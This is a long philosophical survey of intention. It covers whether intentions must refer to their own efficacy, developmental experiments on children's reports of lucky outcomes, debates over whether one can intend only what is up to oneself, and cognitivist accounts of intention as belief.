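People can also have intentions about how effective their intentions are. A man who notices that he rarely does what he has resolved to do may intend to become better at it. Ferrero allows that the man's new intention refers to the efficacy of his other intentions. But it doesn't change what those other intentions are about. When he intends to ring his sister on Friday, his goal is still just to ring her.

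Ferrero's account doesn't solve the problem of deviant chains. His definition of executive success requires the goal to come about non-deviantly, by the proper operation of the attitude, but it leaves open what makes an operation proper. Still, the account leaves it to theorists to define successful pursuit of a goal, while the person who intends something needs only to have the goal and be able to pursue it. This is an improvement, because if the right causal route were part of what each person intends, everyone who intends anything would somehow have in mind a condition that philosophers have struggled to state.

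His three questions also separate two demands that the efficacy requirement can blur. Whether a goal is attainable bears on whether the person ought to have the intention, while whether she attains it *through* the intention bears on executive success. Nothing was wrong with the intention of the man walking to the pump, since he could have soaked himself and knew it, but a hose soaked him first. An intention to bring about sunshine is faulty from the start, and remains so even if the sun comes out. If Ferrero is right, the content reading of the efficacy requirement loses its main support, but the other readings are unaffected because they don't depend on self-reference.

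### How children judge lucky outcomes

Psychologists have studied when children begin to distinguish what they intended from what they wanted. Lucky outcomes are useful for this because a child can get what she wanted without doing what she intended. In earlier experiments, a child who hit the target she had chosen also got what she wanted, so she could answer questions about what she "meant" to do by thinking only about her desires. Phillips and colleagues designed a game to prevent this.

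Three groups of 23 children, aged four, five and six, took part. Each child chose one of six coloured cans, aimed a water-pistol at it and fired, and a can fell. Some cans contained sweets or raisins and some were empty. The experimenter controlled which can fell, and even adults didn't notice. This made it possible to give every child four trials of each kind: hitting the chosen can and finding a prize, hitting it and finding nothing, hitting another can and finding a prize, and hitting another can and finding nothing. After each shot the experimenter asked which colour the child had meant to shoot. A card of the chosen colour stayed in view as a reminder.

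Phillips and colleagues also tested 24 autistic young people, averaging about 13 years old, and 24 young people with learning disabilities of similar age and verbal ability. They published no averages for the six-year-olds. The average number of right answers out of four, where guessing would give two, was as follows.

| Outcome | Age 4 | Age 5 | Autistic group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
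| Chosen can, prize | 3.87 | 3.96 | 3.63 | 3.83 |
| Chosen can, no prize | 2.83 | 3.74 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| Other can, prize | 3.35 | 3.78 | 2.67 | 3.88 |
| Other can, no prize | 3.43 | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.96 |

The four-year-olds had most trouble when they hit the can they had chosen and found it empty. They tended to say they had meant to hit the other one, even though they were holding the can they had chosen and the matching card was a few inches away. Phillips and colleagues suggest that some of them may have hoped the experimenter would hand over the other can. After a miss, a lucky prize made no significant difference to the four-year-olds' answers. The game therefore shows that younger children are worse at reporting what they meant to do, but gives little evidence that good luck in particular misleads them.

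The autistic group did worse than the comparison group after misses, whether or not there was a prize. They more often said that they had meant to hit the can that fell. Phillips and colleagues took this as a sign that the autistic group had difficulty understanding intention, but also considered that the participants may have found it hard not to name the can they were holding, or may have kept poor track of their own intentions. A later study, *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism*, found that autistic children were as able as others to complete an action that an experimenter had tried and failed to perform. Children didn't have to report anything in that task, which may be why the results differ.

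Carolyn Schult's 2002 experiment, described by Liao, Li and Deák in *Can unpredicted outcomes be intended?* (2011), gave a clearer result about luck. Children aged three, four and five said which of several coloured buckets they would try to hit, and then threw a beanbag. If the bucket they hit had a picture inside, they won a prize. When the children hit the bucket they had chosen and won, or hit a different one and won nothing, all the age groups correctly said which bucket they had been trying to hit. But when they hit the wrong bucket and won anyway, the three-year-olds and some of the four-year-olds said they had been trying to hit that one. Very few five-year-olds made mistakes.

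Liao and colleagues saw a problem with the beanbag game. Throwing a beanbag into a bucket is hard for a small child, and some throws missed every bucket. A child who hit the wrong one might truthfully say she had been trying to hit it, if she had been trying to hit *any* bucket. They therefore built two games that needed no skill. In one, the child dropped a ball into a hole in a box after learning that it would open the door directly below. On some trials, a hidden diagonal passage sent the ball to the other door, where there might be a sticker. In the other game, a hidden magnet pulled a toy puppy into the wrong room. The children had no reason to think either result was possible, so they could hardly have intended it.

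The first experiment involved 32 four-year-olds and 33 five-year-olds at a kindergarten in Chongqing. When the wrong door or room produced a sticker, the four-year-olds averaged only 0.35 right answers out of two about which one they had tried for. Guessing would give an average of one, so most of them were claiming they had intended the lucky result. The five-year-olds averaged exactly one. Both groups did much better when the wrong door or room held nothing, with the four-year-olds averaging 1.53 and the five-year-olds 1.65. In a second experiment, eight of the eleven six-year-olds who had a lucky result reported their original intention correctly in both games.

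Liao and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a "positivity bias", a tendency to credit good results to one's own efforts. They also report that the children found luck harder than the opposite mismatch, in which the plan works but there is no sticker. The first experiment supports this, but in the second, the four- and five-year-olds were right on 35 per cent of the lucky trials and 41 per cent of the opposite trials, which is not a significant difference. The children in the first experiment also misreported what they had *expected*. After a lucky result, they often said they had thought the ball would open the door it did open. Perhaps, after a surprising result, they had trouble remembering any earlier state of mind that didn't match it, including their intentions.

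None of these experiments tests quite the distinction that the nephew's case illustrates. The children had to remember which target they had chosen. A closer test would let a child hit the *chosen* bucket by a fluke, for example when the beanbag bounced off a chair, and ask whether she had hit it the way she meant to. Every hit in the water-pistol game was a fluke of this kind, since the experimenter's switch selected the can, but the children didn't know that. The nearest evidence may be about movements with no intention behind them. *When a Circle Becomes the Letter O* mentions findings that preschool children fail to recognise sneezes and knee-jerk reactions as unintentional.

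Nine-month-old babies already respond differently to intentional actions and accidents, according to Proft, Schuenemann and Rakoczy (2019), but children under five do badly on more complex verbal tasks. Children may therefore have some grasp of the difference long before they can explain it or apply it to themselves.

These results bear a little on the dispute about the content of intentions. A four-year-old who picks the red can, aims at it and fires surely intends to hit it, whatever she says afterwards. If she can't yet distinguish what she intended from what happened by luck, it seems less likely that her intention already represents itself as the cause of its own success. Searle could answer that her intention has this content but she can't yet report it, and an experiment that relies on children's reports can't rule this out.

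## Whether we can intend only what is up to us

An intention succeeds only if it helps to bring about what the person intends. It may seem to follow that she cannot intend anything that her intending couldn't help to bring about. But it doesn't follow, since she might simply have an intention that is bound to fail. Philosophers who think that people can intend only what is "up to them" therefore need a further argument, and they disagree about what the restriction is. Bratman distinguished three versions of it:

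- *The own action condition.* A person can intend only her own actions.
- *The control condition.* A person can intend only what she believes she can control.
- *The settle condition.* A person can intend only what she believes her intending it would settle.

Suppose a woman planning a picnic wants to bring the bread, wants her small son to wear a coat, and wants her sister to come. The own action condition lets her intend only to bring the bread. The control condition also lets her intend that her son wear a coat, provided she believes she can make him. She doesn't control her sister, who is a free adult, but her sister has never turned down an invitation. The woman can therefore believe that if she intends her sister to come, and so invites her, her sister will come, which is enough to meet the settle condition.

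Each condition is weaker than the one before it, in that it allows a kind of object that the earlier one excludes. But the own action condition does not strictly imply the other two. Beating a chess champion would be a beginner's own action, so that condition alone allows him to intend it, although he doesn't believe that he controls the result or that his intending would settle it. The order becomes strict if one adds, as Reid did, that the person must believe the action to be in her power. Control and settling are also hard to separate in practice. Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, observes that Harman, Velleman and Annette Baier use "up to you" and "within your control" interchangeably, whereas Bratman distinguishes them.

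### Whether intentions concern only one's own actions

Baier defended the own action condition in the 1970s. We form our intentions by making up our minds, and Baier held that they must also concern our own future actions. She proposed a "principle of the delimited sovereignty of intention", on which we may intend only what we can do or initiate. English grammar seems to support her, since people usually say that they intend *to do* something, without saying who will do it. If a father says he intends that his son tidy his room, a defender of the condition will take him to mean that he intends to do whatever it takes to get his son to tidy it.

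Kirk Ludwig argues that intending that something be so is always intending to bring it about. In his example, a host intends that Bud and Pearl sit next to each other at his party, but forgets to invite them. They hear about the party anyway, turn up, and happen to sit together. The host has what he wanted, but he hasn't carried out his intention. Ludwig explains that this is because he did nothing in pursuit of it.

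As with the man who got soaked by a hose on his way to the pump, what the host intends need not include what it takes to carry out his intention. He may not even need to *do* anything. If he believes that Bud and Pearl will sit together as long as Sally isn't there, his intention may take effect merely by keeping him from inviting her.

Carlos Núñez, a philosopher who argues against all three conditions, gives an example that is even harder for Ludwig. One morning a general orders his troops to march south the next day, certain that they will obey. By the afternoon he has nothing left to do about it, so he no longer intends to do anything to bring the march about. But if a lieutenant struggling to decipher the order asks whether he intends the troops to march south, he will say yes. It would also be irrational for him to plan to cut off their provisions if he believed that this would stop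 the march. One could insist that he still intends to monitor the troops' progress and avoid interfering with it, but Núñez replies that the general is concerned with his troops, not with managing his own mind. A conference abstract, *I intend that we J* (2020), similarly claims that a person can intend that she and others do something together without intending to do anything that contributes to it.

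Ferrero argues more generally against the own action condition. Whatever a person does to carry out an intention has to start from her own powers, where she is, and what she can see of her surroundings, but her goal can be far away. She only needs to be able to represent the goal, tell whether things are moving towards it, and adjust what she does. The goal can therefore be a remote effect of her action, the result of her leaving something alone, or someone else's action. Ferrero first argues this about aiming, then asks whether anything about intentions changes it. Intentions are more stable than aims, have to be consistent with one another, reach further into the future and often come with a plan. None of these features requires the goal to be the person's own action, and even the plan may include steps that other people will take.

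Ferrero thinks people nearly always say "I intend to" because the most useful thing to tell others about an intention is usually what one will be doing. A verb such as "drive" conveys a whole pattern of movement and attention, and there is no need to name the driver, who will normally be the speaker. He grants that, in a sense, whatever else a person intends, she always intends her own successful pursuit of it. But he thinks this is uninformative, because "succeed" gives her nothing specific to work towards.

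Ferrero even doubts that a person's intention is normally directed at her own action as a separate thing. On his view, someone who intends to exercise tomorrow has already begun a single course of guided conduct, and the exercise will be a later stage of it. But if she expects to be too lazy tomorrow and arranges tonight for something that will manipulate her into exercising, she is treating her future self much as she would treat another person. If Ferrero is right, the own action condition models intending on a relation that people have mainly to the actions of others.

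### How people use the words

Baier's condition may still describe how people talk. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, tested this on sentences from a database of newspapers and magazines. They collected 30 to 100 uses of each of three intention verbs ("intend", "plan" and "decide") and three desire verbs ("want", "wish" and "hope"). What followed an intention verb referred to the agent herself in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for the desire verbs. One of the few exceptions was a sentence about someone who intended a bomb to have a certain use.

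Without knowing which verb the writer had used, two coders also rated how controllable each intended or desired thing was, on a scale from −2 to +2. The averages for the desire verbs ran from −0.28 for "wish" to 0.24 for "want", and those for the intention verbs from 0.94 for "plan" to 1.46 for "decide". When Malle and Knobe looked only at sentences about the agent's own actions, the difference was smaller but still significant, with averages of 0.62 for desire and 1.24 for intention. This suggests that control affects the choice of verb even when the own-action condition is met.

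They then gave 109 students sentences with the verb missing and five verbs to choose from. For "Enja _____ her husband to pick up their daughter from the airport", 85 per cent chose "wanted". For "I am serious: I _____ you to be back by midnight!", 93 per cent chose "want". But for "I am serious: I _____ to be back by midnight!", 82 per cent chose an intention verb.

The completion results are weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody says "she decided her husband to pick up their daughter", and "planned" and "hoped" are no better, so only "wanted" and "intended" fit the grammar. The students may have been avoiding a stiff construction rather than expressing a view about what Enja can intend. The newspaper data have a similar limit, because "intend" usually takes an infinitive. In a separate sample of 110 uses, 97 per cent of the active forms had one.

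An attitude can also be about one's own action without being an intention. Malle and Knobe had students complete three sentences about a woman moving to Europe, which would be her own action in each. An intention verb was chosen by 84 per cent when she had already given notice, 41 per cent when the sentence said only that the move would be "next year", and 15 per cent when it was a childhood dream to be realised "some day". Malle and Knobe conclude that people also look for signs that the person is committed and has reached the attitude by reasoning.

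They present this as a study of the concepts people use to understand one another, and set aside what desires and intentions really are. Their results can explain why "I intend that my sister come" sounds odd, but cannot show that no state with the role of an intention could be about one's sister.

### Two arguments for the settle condition

Most philosophers who give up the own action condition still think that people can intend only what they can in some way settle. Like the efficacy requirement in general, this claim has a power reading and a belief reading. Malle and Knobe expect ordinary speakers to favour the belief reading. They expect them to say that a driver intends to start her car if she doesn't know that its alternator is broken, but only wishes to if she knows. Baier first stated her principle in terms of what a person *can* do, but in 1997 she put it in terms of what the person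 *believes* to be beyond her control. Alonso thinks that Harman and Velleman also mainly have belief in mind. He states their condition as the requirement that one may intend to do something only if one believes that one will do it if one intends to.

"Settling" is ambiguous too. In *How To Share An Intention*, Velleman (1997) writes that an intention settles an issue "both actually and notionally". It settles the issue actually by causing things to turn out one way, and notionally because the person now regards the question as closed. Harman and Velleman hold that she closes the question by believing she will act as intended, but Bratman thinks she can be settled on acting without that belief.

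Even if intentions normally settle things in fact, it isn't obvious why anyone has to *believe* that hers would. Sleeping pills normally work whether or not the person who takes one has an opinion about them. Alonso reconstructs two arguments that try to close this gap. Harman's runs roughly like this:

1. If a person intends to do something, she believes that she will do it.
2. If she intends to do it, she also believes that she intends to.
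3. Practical reasoning, like reasoning about what is true, aims at a coherent view that leaves as little as possible unexplained.
4. Her view leaves it unexplained why she will do the thing, unless she also believes that her intention will lead her to do it.
5. So she can coherently form the intention only if she believes that if she intends to do the thing, she will do it.

The word "coherently" limits the conclusion. If the argument works, someone who intends a thing without this belief has an incoherent view, but such an intention may still be possible. The argument therefore supports the rational reading of the efficacy requirement more directly than the belief reading.

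Its first premise is also very controversial, and Harman's defence of it would make the argument circular. In the same 1976 article, he argues that a person intentionally wins at chess or shoots a bull's-eye only if she can do it at will and knows that she can. On Alonso's reconstruction, Harman then assumes that intending has a similar requirement, so that a person who intends to win believes that if she intends to win, she will. Since she also believes that she intends to win, she can conclude that she will win. This defence relies on the settle condition, which the argument above derives from the first premise, so together they give someone who doubts both no reason to accept either.

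Velleman's argument doesn't assume that intending involves believing. It starts from deliberation, and with the steps that Alonso adds it runs as follows:

1. When a person deliberates about whether to do something, she is trying to settle a question that she takes to be up to her.
2. She typically forms an intention at the end of deliberation, as her answer to that question.
3. In deliberating, she uses the concept of an intention, which is the concept of a state that normally leads to the action.
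4. She is therefore aware that the thing must be such that she would do it if she intended to, and this awareness leads her to form the intention only if she believes that she would.

Aristotle's account of deliberation supports the first step. But Alonso finds the argument underspecified, and the move from an agent's awareness to a limit on what she can intend needs more support. The argument also leaves open whether intentions that don't come from deliberation, such as an intention to wave to a friend, must meet the condition.

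### Fellowships, bull's-eyes and evenings at home

Velleman's main example is an academic who applies for a research fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year, knowing that she can't hold both. Like the woman who applied for two picnic lawns, she can sensibly aim at both and let the institutions decide. Velleman says she probably can't intend to get either, because she knows the outcome isn't up to her. Having a goal motivates her to take steps but doesn't settle whether she will achieve it, so her two goals can conflict without irrationality. She can't rationally intend both results, because that would mean settling two questions in incompatible ways.

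She can, however, intend to *try* for the fellowship. David Pears saw no real difference between intending to try and intending to succeed, since a person who tries and fails will admit, if asked, that she hasn't done what she intended. Velleman answers that "intend" has a broad sense that covers any goal a person acts on, and that this is the sense in which she failed. If asked more carefully what she had settled on doing, she could say that she had settled only on trying, and that she had tried.

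She can also intend to improve her chances of getting the fellowship, which is more than trying for it but less than getting it. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a work on the logic of intention, relies on a "control constraint" that allows for this. In its example, a patient can take a treatment that lowers her chance of losing her teeth by 50 per cent. She controls the reduction, because she can choose the treatment, but not the fact that a 50 per cent chance remains. Similarly, a taxpayer controls whether she pays her taxes but not whether the monarch spends the money in ways she dislikes. On this view, people can intend one aspect of a situation without intending everything that comes with it, and the aspect they control may be a probability.

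The unskilled marksman is a harder case for Velleman. He fires in order to hit the target, but Velleman says that he can't be decided on hitting it, because the result is "not sufficiently within his control". His control is limited only by his own lack of skill, not by a committee. It is also unclear how much skill would be enough. If the marksman has to be certain of hitting, an excellent shot who misses one time in twenty never intends to hit anything. If he only has to think it likely, he might begin to intend it at some point in his training, even though he aims, breathes and squeezes the trigger just as he did the week before. Davidson's example of a man who tries to make ten carbon copies at once, and doubts that he is succeeding, raises the same difficulty.

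Harman noticed that there are also intentions that seem hardly needed to bring about what is intended. A man may intend to stay at home tonight when he would have stayed there anyway, unless he had formed an intention to do something else. Harman calls this a *negative* intention. It serves more to ensure that the man won't do something else than to make him stay at home. With a *positive* intention, such as to go to the theatre, the person normally acts because of the intention and wouldn't do so otherwise. Harman thinks that both kinds settle what the person will do, because either is normally sufficient for the result.

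The evening at home brings out a weakness in the condition as Alonso states it. A person has to believe that *if* she intends something, it will happen. But everyone believes that if they intend the sun to rise tomorrow, it will rise. The condition may still be true, but it can't explain why nobody can intend the sunrise. Requiring the person to believe that the thing will happen *only* if she intends it would exclude the sunrise, but also the evening at home. Harman's remarks on negative intentions suggest a weaker requirement, that the person believe her intention would make a difference in some circumstances. The man can believe this about his evening, for example because a friend might ring up with a spare ticket, but nobody believes it about the sunrise.

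### Two people and one sofa

The settle condition seems to make it impossible for people to intend to do things together. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, extends an example from Margaret Gilbert. Two friends are walking together down Fifth Avenue, and a stranger is walking beside them at the same pace. All three avoid bumping into one another, and each may be doing what suits him best given what the others are doing, but only the friends are walking *together*. Bratman attributes this difference to the friends' shared intention to walk together, which he says consists partly in each of them intending that *they* walk.

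On Bratman's view, each friend must intend that they both walk, not only that he himself walks. This intention requires him to look for means to their joint walk and avoid plans that would prevent it, so he has a reason to slow down if his friend hurts an ankle. But "I intend that we walk" violates the own-action condition, which Bratman grants is initially plausible for ordinary intentions. To solve this problem, Searle posits a special attitude of "we-intending", different in kind from ordinary intending, whereas Bratman wants to use the same kind of intention that individuals have when they act alone.

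Velleman objects that if a man intends that he and a woman lift a heavy sofa, he has to regard himself as having settled what both of them will do. He then can't think that it is still up to her whether she lifts her end. If he leaves that to her, he hasn't settled whether they will lift the sofa. The same is true of her, so it seems that each of them would have to settle the same question alone. The problem doesn't arise for a commanding officer, who can decide what he and his soldiers will do because they will follow his orders. Nor does it arise if each person intends only to lift one end and hopes that the other will do the same. But then lifting the sofa is merely a goal they share, and neither of them has settled whether they will lift it.

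Bratman's answer, which Alonso sets out, is that two people can both settle the same matter if three things are true:

- each of them intends, or will intend, that they do it together;
- each will keep this intention if and only if the other does;
- if both intend it, they will do it, through those intentions and in the right way.

In the case of the sofa, each person's intention helps to sustain the other's, and together the two intentions lead them to lift it. Each can then correctly believe that their own intention settles whether they lift the sofa, partly through its effect on the other person. Bratman shows that two people can both settle a question when their intentions depend on each other, whereas Velleman had assumed that one person's settling it leaves nothing for anyone else to settle. Velleman accepted Bratman's point in a footnote to his article, and said that he was letting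 his objection stand only because Bratman had quoted and discussed it.

Velleman still preferred a different account, based on Gilbert's idea of a "pool of wills", in which two people hold one intention between them. One person says "I will if you will", and the other says the same. On Gilbert's interpretation, each person's commitment depends on the other's commitment, not on the other's acting first, so neither has to wait for the other to act, and the second statement commits them both. Velleman thinks that the two statements together amount to "We will", which leads them to act. He doesn't mind that this intention is partly spoken and isn't in anyone's head, since he thinks a person can also decide something by saying it aloud. A man in an armchair may get himself to go for a walk by announcing that he is going, because he doesn't want to have said something false.

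### Relying instead of believing

Bratman's answer shows how both people could be right to believe that they settle what they do. Alonso thinks it still requires too much belief. He imagines a man who wants to dance the tango with Maria at a party. The man invites her, and she says she will let him know. She is indecisive, and he has no more reason to believe she will decide to dance than that she won't. He therefore doesn't believe that his intending would settle whether they dance. Yet Alonso thinks the man can intend that they dance, if he *relies* on her coming to intend it too.

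Relying on something, in Alonso's sense, is being disposed to deliberate, plan and act on the basis that it is so. A climber who relies on a rope to hold her weight chooses her route and makes her moves on that basis. She would do the same if she believed it would hold, but belief and reliance have different standards. A belief is correct if it is true, and it needs sufficient evidence to be justified. Reliance is correct if it guides a person's thinking in a way that serves her ends. A mathematician can rely on an assumption she thinks false in order to derive a contradiction from it. But relying on the rope will help the climber only if it holds. In cases like hers, Alonso says, reliance is justified if it is a good means to an end the person has and she doesn't have sufficient evidence that what she relies on is false.

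He therefore revises the settle condition so that one may intend to do something only if one *relies* on its being true that one will do it if one intends to. A smoker who has failed to give up before can meet this condition without believing that he will succeed this time, and so can a determined but unskilled marksman. The revision still allows every case that the older version allowed, because a person who uses a belief to guide her planning relies on what she believes. Alonso claims only that the condition should take this form if there is such a condition, but he also suggests why there might be one. Someone who intends to act, and relies on her intention to lead to the action, can make further plans on the basis that she will act, which helps her coordinate what she does over time and with other people.

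Alonso's examples are plausible, but it isn't clear that people always rely on their intentions in this way. Núñez describes a man who intends to walk to work before it rains. The clouds are far off and he is 99 per cent sure he will make it, but he takes an umbrella because getting wet would be terrible. If he were planning on the basis that he will arrive dry, he would leave it at home. Alonso could reply that people rely on things for some purposes and not for others. The man relies on arriving before the rain when he sets out on foot, but not when he decides what to carry. That seems right, but it weakens the condition a good deal. Even a very bad marksman might meet it, because he might rely on hitting the target when he decides where to point the gun, though he plans almost nothing else on that basis.

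### Intending what friends will freely do

Núñez thinks that philosophers have set too strict a limit on what we can intend. He says he intends that he and his friends get together for beers on Friday, though he knows that they may have better things to do. He starts by assuming that an intention is whatever state plays the role of an intention. Drawing on Bratman and Alfred Mele, he describes that role in terms of three dispositions: to keep to the goal, to rule out other goals that one believes would prevent it, and to work out the means and take them.

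Núñez can have all these dispositions towards an evening with friends. He can treat Friday as fixed in his plans, send emails and make calls, and put off reminding one friend about a debt because that might keep that friend away. If these dispositions make up an intention when the goal is to go for a run, it is hard to see why they wouldn't when the goal is for friends to meet. His lack of control over what his friends decide doesn't explain why, because a weak chess player who badly wants to beat a strong one can have the same three dispositions towards winning, and winning would be his own action.

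Velleman could reply that Núñez has only a goal, together with an intention to try to bring the friends together. But Velleman distinguishes goals from intentions by saying that a person can rationally have conflicting goals, and Núñez is disposed to rule out conflicting ends. A better reply is to ask why anyone would rule them out when the result depends on other people. If Núñez's friends may well say no, it would be sensible to invite his sister to dinner on the same evening and see who accepts, just as the academic applied for two posts. The less he thinks the evening is up to him, the less reason he has to treat it as settled, and the more his state will resemble aiming. We should expect this on Velleman's view, since intentions have to be consistent *because* they settle things.

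This reply shows that people will often merely aim at what others will freely do, but not that they can never intend it. Núñez may care so much about Friday that he turns down everything else, and then he has the whole set of dispositions, whatever he believes about his chances. He is willing to let others reserve the word "intention" for cases where the person believes that she can settle the matter, and to call his own state a "practical commitment". He claims that the two states work in the same way and answer to the same rational requirements. But they differ in at least one practical way. If a man says that he intends to be out on Friday and believes that he can settle it, his wife can lend someone his chair. If he is only committed to an evening that his friends may call off, she should ask him again on Friday afternoon.

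Núñez thinks there are limits to what people can intend. He considers someone who wants it to be sunny today and believes that nothing she does could affect the chances. She has no steps to take towards sunshine, no conflicting plans to give up, and no occasion to intervene. She would therefore have no occasion to exercise the dispositions that make up an intention, so he thinks it plausible that she can't intend it. On his view, the obstacle is her belief that sunshine is *completely* beyond her influence, so a man who thinks that dancing makes rain slightly more likely could intend that it rain.

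## Whether an intention is a belief, a desire with a belief, or neither

Núñez assumes that an intention is whatever state plays a certain role in a person's life, and uses this to explain why nobody can intend sunshine. Philosophers who say what the state consists of explain this differently. Cognitivists about intention hold that intending to do something is, or at least involves, believing that one will do it. Others think an intention is just a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. Bratman and Mele think it is a state people have in addition to their beliefs and desires.

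### Intention as belief

A woman who intends to hold a picnic on Saturday will usually say "I'm going to have a picnic on Saturday", the same words she would use to state a belief about Saturday. Paul Grice noticed that it would be odd for her to say "I intend to have a picnic, but I might not". Cognitivism explains the oddity, because on this view she would be stating a belief and then expressing doubt about it. Davidson replied that saying "I will" may require the belief, since nobody should assert it without believing it, but that this leaves open whether the intention requires the belief too.

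Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* gives an argument that doesn't depend on what people say. If a woman is about to open a door and doesn't know there is a cat behind it, she may be going to let the cat out, but she doesn't intend to.

In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler defend the strongest version of cognitivism, on which an intention simply is a belief that rests on practical reasoning. They take an example from Anscombe, in which a student says "I am going to fail this exam". She may have concluded this because she hasn't studied, or she may have decided to fail, perhaps to impress someone she is in love with. She believes the same thing in both cases, but her belief is an intention only if it rests on what she sees as good about failing, rather than on evidence that she will fail.

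Marušić and Schwenkler also describe Daniel, whose friend asks whether he will be at a wedding. He answers by thinking about what it would cost and whether he would enjoy it, not about how often he has attended weddings in the past. Answering a question about the future this way makes sense if deciding to go and coming to believe that he will go are the same step.

On this account, practical reasoning can settle only some questions about the future. Daniel can settle whether he will be at the wedding by asking whether it is worth going, because his going is up to him. The weather isn't up to him, so he can't settle whether it will rain by asking whether rain would be nice. He may well believe it will stay dry, but he can't properly hold that belief on the grounds that would make it an intention.

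The account also has to explain why people don't intend everything they expect to bring about. Petra intends to fly to Paris and believes that flying will contribute to global warming, which she took into account when she decided. Bratman objects that a cognitivist seems committed to saying she intends to contribute to global warming. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that she will buy a ticket *in order to* fly, but won't pollute in order to do anything. Her belief about the pollution is a prediction about her plan and is not part of the plan's means and ends.

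### Epistemic freedom and wishful thinking

Velleman's early theory explains more fully how a belief could produce an action. He thinks that people want to know what they are doing. Once a woman expects to walk to the park, she has a motive to walk there, because otherwise she would be wrong about herself. On this view, an intention is an expectation that makes itself true. But an insomniac may lie awake because he believes that he won't get to sleep, and he doesn't intend to lie awake. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* uses this example to explain why Velleman also requires the expectation to come from a desire for it to come true.

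Beliefs of this kind give a person what Velleman calls *epistemic freedom*. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016) describes Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Suppose that she will do whichever she concludes she will do, because she has concluded it. Then either conclusion would be correct, and her evidence doesn't require her to believe one rather than the other. Holton makes the general point in *Free Will XV* that a person can be in a position to correctly affirm any one of several mutually inconsistent claims.

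She has no such freedom about the weather. If she correctly concludes that tomorrow will be sunny, her conclusion won't have made it sunny, and the opposite conclusion would have been wrong. Velleman can therefore derive the efficacy requirement from the nature of the belief. Deciding is choosing among beliefs that would each make themselves true, so she can't decide what the weather will be.

Grice thought that this made decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Before the woman decides on her picnic, she has no particular evidence that there will be one. She then comes to believe that there will be, because she likes the idea. We would criticise a man who, for the same reason, came to believe that his lottery ticket would win.

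Harman and Velleman reply that a person doesn't need the evidence in advance, as long as she knows she will have it once she forms the belief. The woman's decision is itself good evidence that the picnic will happen, but the man with the lottery ticket has no more evidence after forming his belief than before.

Rae Langton objected that this reply assimilates intention to faith. Suppose a man has to leap a chasm and has no evidence that he can, but knows that he will succeed if he believes he will. He meets Harman and Velleman's condition, but it is doubtful whether he could simply adopt the belief, or whether doing so would be reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Setiya's solution is that intentions can be exempt from the usual demand for evidence when the person knows how to do the thing. People know how to hold picnics, but this man doesn't know how to clear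 the chasm. If Setiya is right, a person's actual ability entitles them to the belief, and merely thinking they had the ability wouldn't be enough.

Marušić and Schwenkler also deny that intentions are leaps of faith. They hold that a person's grounds must be that the *action* is worth doing, whereas the man at the chasm would be forming a belief because the belief is useful. This excludes him but not the man with the lottery ticket, who is thinking about how good it would be to win, not about the advantages of believing he will. To exclude the man with the ticket, they have to add that winning isn't up to him. Their account therefore assumes the restriction to what is up to a person, whereas Velleman's derives it from how the belief works.

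Velleman's derivation faces its own difficulty, which Bratman calls the problem of promiscuity. If people tend to do what they expect to do, a woman who expects to trip over a step should have some motive to trip. Velleman needn't call her expectation an intention, because she doesn't want to trip. But the mechanism that is supposed to get her to the park would still incline her to trip, whereas she will probably slow down and watch her feet.

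Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, avoids the charge of wishful thinking by treating every intention as a prediction from evidence. On his view, someone who is deciding what to do is working out what she will do. She knows from experience that she acts to bring about certain outcomes, such as her own well-being. She infers that she will pursue one of them, and then what she is most likely to do to bring it about. For Ratoff, evidence about what she will do is a reason to do it only if it concerns what she will do as an end or as a means, and leads her to do it in the right way. A man who knows from experience that he will offend his host does not thereby have a reason to offend him.

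This theory seems weakest when people decide to act out of character. A man who has never kept a resolution to ring his sister has poor evidence that he will ring her on Friday, but he can still decide to. Ratoff assumes that other cognitivists have dealt with cases in which people intend to do something they doubt they will do, so his theory depends on their replies.

### People who doubt that they will succeed

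The best-known of these cases is Davidson's carbon copier. A man is writing with carbon paper between his sheets, and presses hard to make ten copies. He doesn't know whether the marks are reaching the bottom sheet, and may doubt it. If they are, Davidson says, he is making ten copies intentionally, although all he knows is that he is trying. If he also *intends* to make ten copies, then intending doesn't require believing that one will succeed.

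Harman and Velleman would say that someone who doubts he will succeed intends only to try. But people can doubt even that they will try. A man may intend to post some bills on his way to work and know that he is forgetful. He doubts that he will remember the bills, so he is no more confident that he will try to post them than that he will post them.

Michael Thompson has a different reply, based on grammar. "She is crossing the road" can be true even if a car hits her halfway across. Similarly, the copier can know that he *is making* ten copies without knowing that this attempt will work, since he can press again if the last sheet is blank. The reply suits people who have already started and can try again. It helps less with intentions for the future, and not at all when there is only one attempt. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) describes a basketball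 player who shoots from behind the halfway line just before time runs out. He knows that such shots rarely go in, but his teammates would be upset if he told them afterwards that he hadn't intended the ball to go in.

Setiya weakens the claim instead. On his principle, someone who is doing a thing intentionally either believes that she is doing it, is more confident of it than she would otherwise be, or is doing it by doing something else that meets one of these conditions. The copier satisfies this principle because he is more confident that he is making ten copies than he would be if he weren't pressing. Sinhababu's counterexample is Bridget, a fidgety girl who often bounces in her chair without meaning to. A wizard has told her, falsely, that if she ever intends to bounce, a spell will make her sit still while it seems to her that she is bouncing. She is 99 per cent sure he is right. He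 then summons a demon that eats people unless they are bouncing. Bridget starts to bounce intentionally, and infers from her belief about the spell that there is only a 1 per cent chance that she is bouncing. She would have been more confident that she was bouncing if she hadn't intended to.

Setiya had tried to rule out cases like Bridget's by suggesting that her confidence should be compared with how confident she would be if she had no intention *and* her automatic movements had stopped. Sinhababu replies that "otherwise" doesn't normally mean this. The story is far-fetched, but it supports the simple explanation that intention and confidence usually go together because people know their intentions usually work. Bridget's confidence drops because she thinks her intention doesn't work.

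Another possibility, developed by Richard Holton, is that intentions, like beliefs, can be partial. Perhaps the woman who applied for two picnic lawns, knowing that she couldn't have both, partly intends to get each, just as someone who has lost her keys may partly believe that they are in the car and partly that they are at the office. Bratman says instead that the woman with the two applications doesn't intend to get either lawn.

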